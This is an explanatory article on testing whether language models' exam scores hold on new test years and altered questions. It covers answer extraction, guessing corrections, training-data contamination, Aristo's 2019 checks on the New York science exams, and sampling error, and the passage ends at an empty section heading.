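# Testing whether a language model's exam score holds on new test years and altered questions

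## What a fixed exam measures and how its score can mislead

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large amount of text. Developers and outside testers give models exams to find out what they can do. Some exams come from schools and competitions, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers. Researchers compiled others to test models, such as MMLU (four-option questions in 57 subjects), GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions), and GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems). A *fixed exam* is a published set of questions and answers used to score many models over time.

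A model can get the same high score on a fixed exam for several reasons. It may have the ability the examiners meant to test. It may have seen the questions during training. Or its developers may have tuned it to that particular exam without ever showing it a question.

### From question to score

To score a model, testers need a prompt (the question plus instructions), a rule for finding the answer in the reply, and a count of correct answers. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, describes one such procedure. The company's multiple-choice prompt includes an instruction to end with a line such as "Answer: A". A program looks for that line and, if it finds none, tries eight looser patterns. It keeps the last match, because a model may correct itself midway. For the 2025 AIME, a script compared the model's number with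 the answer key, and a second language model served as backup. *Accuracy* is the share of questions on which the extracted answer matches the key. When testers ask each question several times (ten times for AIME 2025), they average over the attempts.

Each of these steps can change the score while the model stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and applied three extraction rules to the same replies. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. The length limit mattered even more. Accuracy was 0.08% when Verma cut replies off after eight tokens (word fragments) and 93.18%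 with a limit of 1,024.

The rule for extracting a model's answer can also change how models rank. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, found that a strict rule ranked the smallest of three Qwen3 models first on MMLU. When they had each model restate its final answer after the word "Answer:", larger models scored higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs exams on many models, measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose developer had reported 65%, and attributes the gap to differences in settings. On the same exam, it recorded 13 to 15% for three older models, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they got no credit for answers that weren't in the required form.

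A ten-percentage-point drop in score between an old exam and a new one is weak evidence of anything unless both tests used the same prompt, length limit and rule for extracting answers.

### What guessing adds

Multiple-choice exams also reward luck. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest. It earns *k* from knowledge and, on average, one in *m* of the remaining 1 − *k* by chance:

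score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

Solving this for *k* gives *k* = (*m* × score − 1)/(*m* − 1). A score of 70% on four-option questions implies *k* = (2.8 − 1)/3 = 60%. If a researcher adds four wrong options to every question, the formula predicts a score of 60% + 40%/8 = 65%. The score drops by five points even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

Examiners have used this reasoning for about a century. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes their correction, which subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by *m* − 1 from the number of right answers. With 70 right and 30 wrong out of 100 four-option questions, that leaves 70 − 30/3 = 60, as before. Most model exams just count right answers, a practice that Balepur and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Check The Scoreboard* because it does not distinguish a lucky guess from understanding.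 If every model answers every question, though, the correction does not change the ranking on a single exam, since it only rescales the scores. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, confirmed this for simulated medical exams, where pass and fail decisions were identical once they had adjusted the pass mark. The correction matters when comparing exams that have different numbers of options.

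The formula's weakness is that it assumes blind guessing, an assumption Frary called simplistic. Candidates can rule out some options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the remaining questions would score 80%. Applying the formula to that score gives 73% as the share of answers it knows. If each question then gains four wrong options that the model cannot rule out, the predicted score is 77%, but the model has to guess among six options and scores 67%. A researcher who trusted the formula would see a score ten points lower than expected and might wrongly suspect that questions had leaked.

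Real models show this pattern. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues took groups of five questions about the same passage from QuALITY, a reading test, and merged their options into one list of 20. The strongest of eleven models fell from 95.5% to 92.3%. A much weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, well below the 62.5% expected from the guessing formula. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular exams from the options alone, without seeing the question. Guessing can therefore explain a fall of the size the formula predicts, and a larger fall could still occur because the model can no longer rule out enough wrong options.

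### Training data, leaks and tuning

*Training data* are the texts a model learns from. Developers usually start with a large general collection, much of it from the web, and then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set, such as solved problems. The *training cutoff* is the date after which the training data contain no new text, as far as outsiders can tell, since few developers publish the data.

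*Held-out questions* are questions that developers use neither to train a model nor to make choices about it. Developers can easily forget the second condition. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best AIME score has used the exam to pick the model, even if none of the versions was trained on AIME questions.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in the training data. An invented question shows the forms it can take:

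> A full tank holds 240 litres. A pump removes 15 litres a minute. After how many minutes is the tank one-quarter full? (A) 4 (B) 8 (C) 12 (D) 16

The pump has to remove 180 litres, so the answer is 12. If a homework forum repeats this question word for word, apart from formatting, that copy is an *exact duplicate*. The training data might also contain a different puzzle, in which a shop has 360 umbrellas, sells 30 a day, and wants to know when a quarter of them will remain. The two texts share almost no words, but a model that has learned to solve the umbrella puzzle can solve the tank question. This makes the umbrella puzzle a *semantic duplicate*, as Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Filters that look for copied wording will catch the forum page but miss the umbrella puzzle.

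A *variant* is an existing question that a researcher has altered in a controlled way for a test. The researcher may change the answer format, by removing the four options or adding four more, or may change the content. For example, if the tank holds 400 litres and the pump removes 20 litres a minute, the answer becomes 15. If the original numbers stay but the question asks when the pump has removed a quarter of the water, the answer becomes 4, although almost every word is the same. The options still include 12, so a model that merely recalls that answer can still choose it.

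*Overfitting to a benchmark* (a standard test for models) means gains on one test that do not carry over to comparable questions, whether or not the test's questions leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) separates two ways a score can become inflated. The first, "benchmaxxing", is writing similar practice questions or tuning a model to the answer format. The second, "benchleaking", is when the test questions themselves enter training. A high score that drops on fresh or altered questions is consistent with either. If a model writes out test questions and their answers word for word when the questions are not in its prompt, that points to a leak. Failure to do so is only weak evidence against a leak, since a model can benefit from a text that it cannot recite.

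*Shallow generalization*, in which a model learns something real about the exam but not much about the subject, is harder to notice. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term for gains that extend to unseen questions from the same test but not to related tests.

### Why exams suit people better than models

An exam estimates a person's knowledge of a whole subject from a sample of it. Frary's example is a list of 1,000 spelling words. An examiner dictates 100 of them at random, a pupil spells 85 correctly, and the examiner estimates that the pupil could spell about 850 of the full list. The same arithmetic works for a model, provided that the sample is random and the model has had no special practice on it. It is easy to keep people from practising on the sample, because the paper stays sealed until the morning of the exam, and publishing it afterwards cannot change the marks of those who sat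 it. But a model trained on web data a year later may have been trained on the paper, the answer key and worked solutions.

Examiners usually want to infer more from a score than how the model would do on the other questions in the list, and that inference can be wrong even if no questions have leaked. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a few questions are enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples expose the mistake.

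They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant example as valid or invalid, and call the correct one *f*\*. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can hold. A "keystone" set is a smallest set of examples that only *f*\*, of all the functions in *F*ₕ, marks correctly throughout. A good exam consists of keystones. The inference from a perfect score to a correct interpretation carries over to models if their possible interpretations, *F*ₗ, form the same set as *F*ₕ. If they do not, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

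To see whether this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. Where a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example. On yes-or-no classification, the models made 55% as many errors as coin-flipping would. Those models, GPT-4o among them, are well behind current ones, so the rates are weak evidence about today's models. Learning a definition from text is also easier than learning to do well on an exam. Whatever the rates, an examiner who has only ever tested people has no grounds for assuming that a model will make the same kinds of mistakes as people. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, raised the same worry about their own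 exam-taking system.

### Five claims inside "general capability"

A capability is what psychologists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. When someone cites an exam score as evidence of "general capability", the phrase can cover at least five claims, each going further beyond the exam's questions than the last.

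| Claim | In terms of the tank question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The score repeats on the same questions | The model answers 12 again tomorrow | Repeated runs with the same prompt and extraction rule |
| It holds on new questions of the same exam | The model solves next year's question about rates | Later test years, newly written copies, secret question sets |
| It survives altered questions | The model answers 4 when a quarter of the water has gone | Variants in format or content |
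| It carries to other exams in the subject | The model does equally well on another board's mathematics paper | Comparison of scores across tests |
| It carries to work outside exams | The model helps an engineer to size a pump | Comparison of scores with results in use |

A model that has memorized the answer key will get the same score each time it takes the same exam, so a steady score doesn't show how the model got it. New questions can expose memorization but may miss shallow generalization, because a model that has practiced for a particular exam can also score well on a later year's test. A drop on new questions may also have a cause other than memorization, such as a harder test that year. Altered versions of the original questions keep more of each question fixed, which leaves fewer possible causes for a drop, although changing a question's content can itself make it harder.

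Searches for leaked questions help explain why a score failed to hold, but they do not directly test any of the five claims. Experiments in which researchers deliberately add test questions to the training data show how much a leak can raise a score, and whether the gain extends to questions that did not leak.

To support the claim about other exams, the scores must show two patterns. Several mathematics tests should rank models in much the same way, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree with one another more closely than with tests of other subjects, such as history, which is called discriminant validity. Without the second pattern, agreement among mathematics tests may only show that stronger models do better at everything, and the scores give no reason to treat "mathematical reasoning" as a separate ability. These ideas go back to work on psychological tests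 in the 1950s. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that people who build exams for models have so far largely ignored such standards.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses two terms from the same tradition for ways a test can fail to measure an ability. The test may leave out part of the ability (construct underrepresentation), or unrelated things may affect the score (construct irrelevance). The models that scored below chance on GPQA Diamond because of their formatting are a clear example of construct irrelevance. Underrepresentation matters most for work outside exams. The tank question supplies every number and has one right answer, while an engineer has to find out how fast the pump really runs and notice that someone left the inlet open. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score of 95% on one random sample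 of exam questions predicts about 95% on another. But they argue that a good exam result guarantees good performance on tasks like the engineer's only if the model has no misunderstandings that a person would not have.

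## An early full check: Aristo on the New York science exams

In 2019 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence reported that its program Aristo had scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions from New York's science exam for 8th-graders, who are about 13. Three years earlier, the best system in a similar challenge had scored 59.3%. Clark and colleagues, who built Aristo, checked the score in four ways. They tested it on exams they had kept hidden, tested it on exams from three newer years, gave it the answer options without the questions, and added wrong options chosen to mislead it.

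The project began because Paul Allen, the institute's founder, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could learn science from books. In a 2003 pilot, people translated 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and the questions into a form the computer could use. When the institute restarted the work in 2013, it required the system to take exam questions exactly as printed.

### How Aristo chose an answer

Aristo consisted of eight programs, called solvers, and a combiner. Each solver gave every option a confidence score. The combiner had been trained on practice questions to decide how much weight to give each solver. It then picked the option with the highest overall confidence.

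Three solvers relied on search and word statistics. The simplest searched a large collection of mostly web text for a sentence that matched both the question and an option. For example, one question asked whether infections may come from mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances or climate changes, and the collection held a sentence about products contaminated with microorganisms. Three other solvers reasoned over stored facts or retrieved sentences. The last two used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that had learned by predicting missing words. The researchers fine-tuned them to score each option, given the question and up to ten retrieved sentences, rather than to write replies as current models do.

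Aristo's high score came mostly from its language models. On the 8th-grade questions, none of the five older solvers with reported results scored above 69.1%. The RoBERTa solver alone scored 88.2%, and the full system scored 91.6%. But the search solver scored 66.6%, which means that a program could answer about two-thirds of these questions just by finding a matching sentence.

### The hidden exams

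The researchers divided the questions into a training part, a development part for tuning, and a test part that stayed hidden from them and from the system during training. They kept each of the state's Regents exams whole within one part. Questions on the same exam can share an introduction or a topic, so splitting them up would have let Aristo train on questions very similar to those in its test.

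Aristo answered 109 of the 119 hidden 8th-grade questions correctly (91.6%). It scored 89.9% on 109 questions for 4th grade and 83.5% on 632 questions from the 12th-grade exam. The researchers used the same version for all three exams, without retuning it.

They also tested Aristo on ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of 7,787 school science questions that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) had published a year earlier in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*. ARC has an Easy set and a Challenge set, and the Challenge set contains only questions that both a search program and a word-statistics program had answered wrongly. Aristo scored 87.0% on the Easy test questions and 64.3% on the Challenge ones, so it was much weaker on questions that simple lookup couldn't answer. Some of that gap comes from the way the Challenge set was made, since Aristo's own search and word-statistics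 solvers get every question in it wrong. But those solvers don't explain the low score, because the RoBERTa solver by itself scored almost the same (64.6%).

Hiding the test questions kept them out of the training that the researchers controlled, but it could not keep them out of the web text that Aristo searched or the text used to train RoBERTa. The researchers had also followed Aristo's score on hidden 8th-grade questions for years, so they could have tuned the system to those questions without reading them.

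### Three newer years

Clark and colleagues also tested Aristo on exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began and were not in any of their datasets. Aristo scored 92.9% on the 4th-grade exams and 93.3% on the 8th-grade ones, slightly above its results on the older exams. The researchers took this as a sign that the system was not overfit.

That conclusion is reasonable as far as tuning to the old papers is concerned. If years of small design choices had suited Aristo to one set of questions, its score should have dropped on new ones. The result is weaker evidence that the exam questions hadn't leaked into the training data, because RoBERTa appeared in 2019 and the 2017 and 2018 papers could already have been online when its developers collected their text.

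Newer exams also can't show whether Aristo had learned science or just this kind of exam. The researchers had first fine-tuned the language models on 87,866 reading-comprehension questions from English exams in Chinese schools, and then on thousands of multiple-choice science questions. These included 665 from 22 earlier 12th-grade Regents exams, as well as older 4th- and 8th-grade questions. A new Regents exam has new questions, but its syllabus, wording and format are similar to those of the earlier exams. Skill can be limited to one style of question. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), simple programs written for ARC did nearly as well on other science questions of the same level but fell to about chance on MMLU.

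### Removing the questions and adding wrong answers

The other two checks concerned the answer options. Careless question writers can give an answer away, for example by making the correct option longer than the rest. To test for such clues, the researchers retrained the RoBERTa solver on the options alone, without the question or any retrieved text. It scored 37.1% over all the test sets, compared with about 25% for guessing. By the guessing formula, that is equivalent to knowing 16% of the answers. On the 12th-grade options, which are longer, it scored 47.9%, equivalent to knowing 31%.

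Clark and colleagues considered these scores low enough to show that the questions were fairly free of such clues, and they credited the professional examiners who wrote the questions. Their conclusion holds for clues that a 2019 model could detect, but later, stronger models have detected many more in the answer options of other exams.

For the last check, the researchers gave each question four more wrong options. They chose these from about 100 correct answers to other questions, taking the four that most strongly attracted the RoBERTa model. The model's score dropped by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers called the test unfair because they had picked the options specifically to confuse the model. Training the model further on eight-option questions reduced the drop to about 10 points.

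In one of the remaining errors, the model was asked for the name of the condition of the outdoor air at a certain time of day. It correctly chose "weather" from the original four options but chose "gradient" when given eight.

Some of the loss would have occurred with any extra options, since they make lucky guesses rarer. By the guessing formula, a model that scores *s* on four options does not know (4/3)(1 − *s*) of the answers, so moving to eight options should cost it

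(4/3)(1 − *s*) × (1/4 − 1/8) = (1 − *s*)/6

The researchers ran the eight-option test on a single RoBERTa model with a simplified search for background text, not on the full Aristo system. That model scored only 69.1% on the original questions, and a weaker model guesses more often, so it has more lucky guesses to lose. It would therefore be misleading to compare the 10 points with the 8.4/6 = 1.4 points that the formula gives for Aristo's 91.6% on the 8th-grade exam. The table applies the formula to the RoBERTa model's own scores.

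| Test set | Four options | Eight options, after retraining | Fall in points | Fall expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regents 4th grade | 87.1% | 76.1% | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Regents 8th grade | 78.9% | 76.4% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Regents 12th grade | 75.3% | 58.0% | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 74.1% | 65.7% | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.5% | 47.7% | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| All | 69.1% | 59.5% | 9.6 | 5.2 |

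Lost guesses could account for about half of the overall fall and nearly all of the fall on ARC-Challenge. On the 8th-grade exam, the model lost slightly less than the formula predicts, a difference of about one question. The 12th-grade result is the clearest sign of a real weakness because, over 632 questions, the model lost four times as much as guessing would explain.

Even these figures may overstate how much science the model knows. All the added options were correct answers to other questions, and retraining may have taught the model to recognise such options instead of teaching it more science.

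### What the score left out

Aristo took only about a quarter of the 8th-grade exam, because Clark and colleagues excluded every question that needed a diagram or a written answer. They excluded diagrams because they were interested in language and reasoning. That left few written-answer questions, since only 38 of the 482 in 13 years of 8th-grade exams did not involve a diagram. Many written-answer questions also call for an explanation, which Aristo could not give.

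This makes it hard to translate 91.6% into a school grade. In New York, a score of 65 meets the standard and anything above 85 meets it with distinction. Clark and colleagues wrote that Aristo would have earned the distinction if those marks applied equally to the questions it took. But pupils are graded on the whole exam. The official scoring chart for June 2019, in the New York State Education Department's *New York State Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2019), also includes a separate performance test in the final score, which Aristo did not take.

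Two years later the institute tested short written answers. Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, removed the options from the ARC questions and collected acceptable answers from people. Only 2,985 of the 7,787 questions were kept, because many made no sense without their options or had too many possible answers. Paid graders gave the best system 81%, while a comparable system scored 92.6% on the multiple-choice originals. The gap overstates the drop in performance, because even perfect answers would get only about 90% from these graders, by the researchers' estimate. When one of the researchers marked a smaller set by hand, the best system got 85.9%.

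So the high scores did not come only from the multiple-choice format, at least for questions that can be answered without options. But an answer of a few words is still much less than the explanations that the New York exam asks for. Clark and colleagues wrote that a machine that had fully understood a textbook should also be able to design an experiment, explain its answers and discuss them with a user.

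### The same questions today

Current models have little room left to improve on ARC. When *Check The Scoreboard* gave 31 models 1,000 randomly chosen ARC test questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 98.1%, ahead of GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 3 at 98.0%. The weakest model, Command R7B, scored 80.0%. Aristo, the record-setting system of 2019, averaged 79.5% across the Easy and Challenge sets, weighted by the number of questions. It would have come last if the sample contained the two sets in the same proportions. The 31 models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since.

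With scores this close together, ARC can hardly rank the best models. Rewording the instructions raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 86.3% to 91.4%, a far bigger change than the gaps between the top models. Researchers call such a test *saturated*, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

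That study, which includes ARC-Challenge, also found that questions strong models get right can still be useful. The researchers had a language model compare how pairs of models had worked through such questions, then used its judgments to predict the models' performance on harder ones. The prediction error was about one-fifth that of a baseline that assumed each new model was as good as the average earlier one. The method was less reliable in science and mathematics than in coding and cybersecurity, and with judges based on models from late 2024, its predictions were too low for the first reasoning models of early 2025.

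A score of 98% on ARC could still be partly due to leaks, since the questions have been public since 2018. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, tested nine open models on 2,228 newly written questions without answer options. The best scored about 97 to 98%, which gives some reassurance.

However, the way the researchers made these questions probably favoured the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them, and a panel of three other models checked them. One panel member, OSS-120B, was also one of the nine models tested, and another graded the replies. The researchers dropped every question on which the panel disagreed, about 4% of the total. If those were mostly hard questions rather than faulty ones, removing them could have raised the top scores by a few points.

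## Sampling error and repeated use of the same questions

Aristo scored 91.6% on the hidden 8th-grade exams and 93.3% on the newer ones. The hidden set had only 119 questions, so the choice of questions could easily produce a gap of that size in either direction by chance. A researcher needs to know how much two scores would differ by chance before interpreting a change between them.

### The error in a single score

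Suppose the questions on an exam are a random sample from a large pool, and a model would answer a share *p* of the pool correctly. The *standard error* is the typical distance between its score on *n* questions and *p*:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In about 95% of samples, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. A year of AIME has 30 questions, so for a model at 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or 5.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way. The difference between two such years includes the sampling error of both, so its interval extends about 15 points either way. If a model gets 27 answers right one year and 23 the next, the 13-point fall is within that interval and is not clear evidence that the model did worse.

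In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended reporting the standard error beside every exam score. He treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". Real exams fit this assumption only roughly. Examiners balance topics and difficulty, which makes two years' exams more alike than random draws would be, but a committee can also set an unusually hard exam.

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. With two separate sets of questions, each set then needs

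*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 90% to 85%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680 questions in each set. Each set would therefore need more than 22 years of AIME papers. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, includes a similar calculation because earlier research had found that test sets of ordinary size were too small for many of the differences papers reported as significant.

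The table applies the two formulas to sets as large as three common exams, for a model that starts at 90%.

| Size of each set | 95% interval for one score | 95% interval for the difference between two sets | Smallest fall detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one year of AIME) | ±10.7 points | ±15.2 points | 29 points |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points | 10 points |
| 1,319 (GSM8K test set) | ±1.6 points | ±2.3 points | 3.5 points |

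The simple formula is unreliable near 100%, where the best models now often score. A model with 30 right answers out of 30 gets a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. With 27 out of 30, the interval runs from 79% to 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval (1927) avoids both problems. It contains every true accuracy *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is calculated from *p* instead of the score. It runs from 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30, and from 74% to 97% for 27 out of 30.

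*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how much this matters by simulating exams with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller exams. The researchers recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals but agree with Miller that the simple formula works well for exams with thousands of questions.

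### Comparing two forms of the same question

A variant gives a sharper test than a new question because the model answers the same question in both forms. A question that is hard in one form is usually hard in the other, so most of the luck in the choice of questions cancels. If *b* questions turn from right to wrong and *c* turn from wrong to right, the fall is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

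SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right. After a researcher alters the questions, the model misses 20 that it had gotten right and gets 6 right that it had missed. Its score drops from 80% to 73%, a fall of 7 points with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 2 to 12 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and the interval would run from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 15.

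The paired result is also convincing because chance alone would rarely produce it. If the alteration made no difference, each of the 26 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur only about 1% of the time.

Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. If 13% of results change, as here, a researcher can detect a 5-point fall with about 400 questions, each asked in two forms. With two separate sets, the researcher would need about 680 questions in each at the scores used earlier.

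Some of the 26 changes may not come from the alteration. A model that solves a question half the time will switch between right and wrong even when the wording stays the same. These switches are equally common in both directions, so they add noise but don't lower the score on average. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful control, a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise.

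Ten variants of each of 20 questions give a less precise estimate than 200 unrelated questions, because a model that cannot solve the original will probably fail most of its variants too. The same paper therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating the error. Grouping can also matter in ordinary exams. In Miller's figures, allowing for it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

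A later test year has no pairs of original and altered questions to compare, because every question is new. This is the main statistical weakness of comparing years. It can be worth accepting, because an altered question keeps much of the original, which the model may already have seen.

### Noise between runs and noise between questions

Most current models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run noise from the noise in the choice of questions. If a tester asks each of *n* questions *K* times and averages the results, the two combine as

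SE² = (*V*(questions) + *V*(runs)/*K*)/*n*

Here *V*(questions) is the variance in the model's success rate from one question to another, and *V*(runs) is the variance of its answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Adding questions reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second.

Averaging over repeated runs can still help a great deal when two models answer the same questions, because pairing has already removed much of the question noise. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the remaining noise usually came mostly from the runs. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging, but only by 2 to 4 points with both.

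Miller's formulas give a similar result for an exam of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. He assumed that difficulty is spread evenly and that the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Going from one run to ten then lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. (Miller prints 7.5 because of a slip in his variance calculation, and the correct figure is 6.8.)

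Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls a model's randomness, is not a good substitute for averaging repeated runs. Miller warns that it can turn run noise into question noise, which such averaging cannot remove. On a coding test, Wang found that most of the noise was question noise at a low temperature and run noise at a higher one, while the total stayed about the same.

#### A check on MathArena's intervals

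Confusing the two kinds of noise can make a result look much more certain than it is. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on newly held mathematics competitions. Each model answered 130 problems four times, and the best one, GPT-5, averaged 91.25%, with a printed 95% interval of 2.4 points either way. Their stated formula is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, with *N* as the number of questions. But the interval matches *N* = 520, the number of answers:

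1.96 × √(0.9125 × 0.0875/520) = 2.4 points

With *N* = 130, the margin of error would be 4.9 points. The paper's margins for individual competitions also match the number of answers rather than the number of problems. For AIME 2025, it reports 95.0% ± 3.9, which matches 120 independent answers, while 30 would give ±7.8. For 20 Project Euler problems, it reports 55% ± 10.9, which matches 80 independent answers, while 20 would give ±21.8.

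Four answers to one problem are not four independent pieces of evidence about a model's ability. If the model can't do the geometry in a problem, it will probably fail all four times. But they are also worth more than one answer, so 4.9 points is too cautious. Wang's data allow an estimate in between. He found that models' success rates on individual questions fit a distribution whose variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/2. On that pattern, half the variance of a single answer comes from the question and half from the run, so with four runs the interval is

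4.9 × √(1/2 + 1/8) = 3.8 points

The printed 2.4 points is therefore too narrow for predicting the model's score on other problems of the same kind. By the same estimate, it is about right for predicting the average of four new runs on the same 130 problems. Using too narrow an interval matters most when someone compares two test years, because the intervals are then supposed to show whether new questions could explain the difference.

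Balunovic and colleagues also tested their method by drawing 100 answers per problem from each of four models and calculating 25 separate scores per model, each from four answers per problem. Each model's scores were close together, which is good evidence that four runs are enough to control run noise. But all 25 scores came from the same problems, so they don't measure how much a model's score would change on a new exam. When ranking the models, they accounted for shared questions with a test that compares two models problem by problem, but they treated each answer as a separate observation, so the ranks probably look somewhat more certain than they should.

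The competitions are still small. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes how MathArena has expanded, reports that MathArena's 2026 edition of AIME has 30 problems and its 2026 edition of HMMT, a similar competition, has 33.

#### Other sources of variation

Researchers sometimes train the same model several times from different random starting points, called seeds, and use the spread of scores to judge whether differences between models are real. Because all the copies answer the same questions, the spread leaves out the noise that comes from the choice of questions. It can also include real differences between the copies. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, Wang found more significant differences than chance would produce on one exam and fewer on another.

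Prompts and graders also add variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

### High accuracy and repeated success

A model can average 97% by always failing the same 3% of questions or by failing any question now and then. In the Google DeepMind report *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how reliably models do easy tasks. The exam has 544 text and image questions in 136 families of four closely related questions. Its strictest measure requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and across the questions in a family.

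The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average on the strict measure was 85.8%. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure that allows several attempts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the leader on the strict measure as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4%.

Some of this gap arises because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The gap also combines inconsistent answers with consistent errors, since a model that always misses one question in a family gives perfectly repeatable results but still does badly on the strict measure. With 136 families, sampling error on a score of 92.4% could be as much as 4.5 points either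 way, so small differences between the top models mean little.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This favours questions on which models are unreliable, so the scores are limited evidence about easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the scores are also weaker evidence about text-only exams. The results do show that a model can have a high average and still fail simple tasks, and that a single run per question cannot separate occasional errors from consistent ones.

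### Models share their luck

Testing more models on the same two exam papers reduces sampling error less than it seems to. If this year's AIME is hard, it will be hard for nearly all of them. Wang found that models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

Suppose ten models each score about 90% on two sets of 30 questions, so that each model's change in score has a standard error of 7.7 points. If the changes were independent, their average would have a standard error of 2.4 points. If the changes have a correlation of 0.5 between models, the standard error of the average is 7.7 × √((1 + 9 × 0.5)/10) = 5.7 points, and adding more models could not bring it below 5.5. Ten models that all drop by 8 points are therefore weak evidence that they had all seen the older exam.

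When two models take the same exam papers, the difficulty of a new paper affects both and largely cancels when we compare how far their scores fell. This makes it easier to tell whether one model fell more than the other, such as when one drops 20 points and a similar one drops 2. Someone who compares dozens of models will still find a few large gaps by chance, so *evalci* adjusts for every comparison a researcher makes, not just the ones that look interesting.

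### Choosing models by their scores

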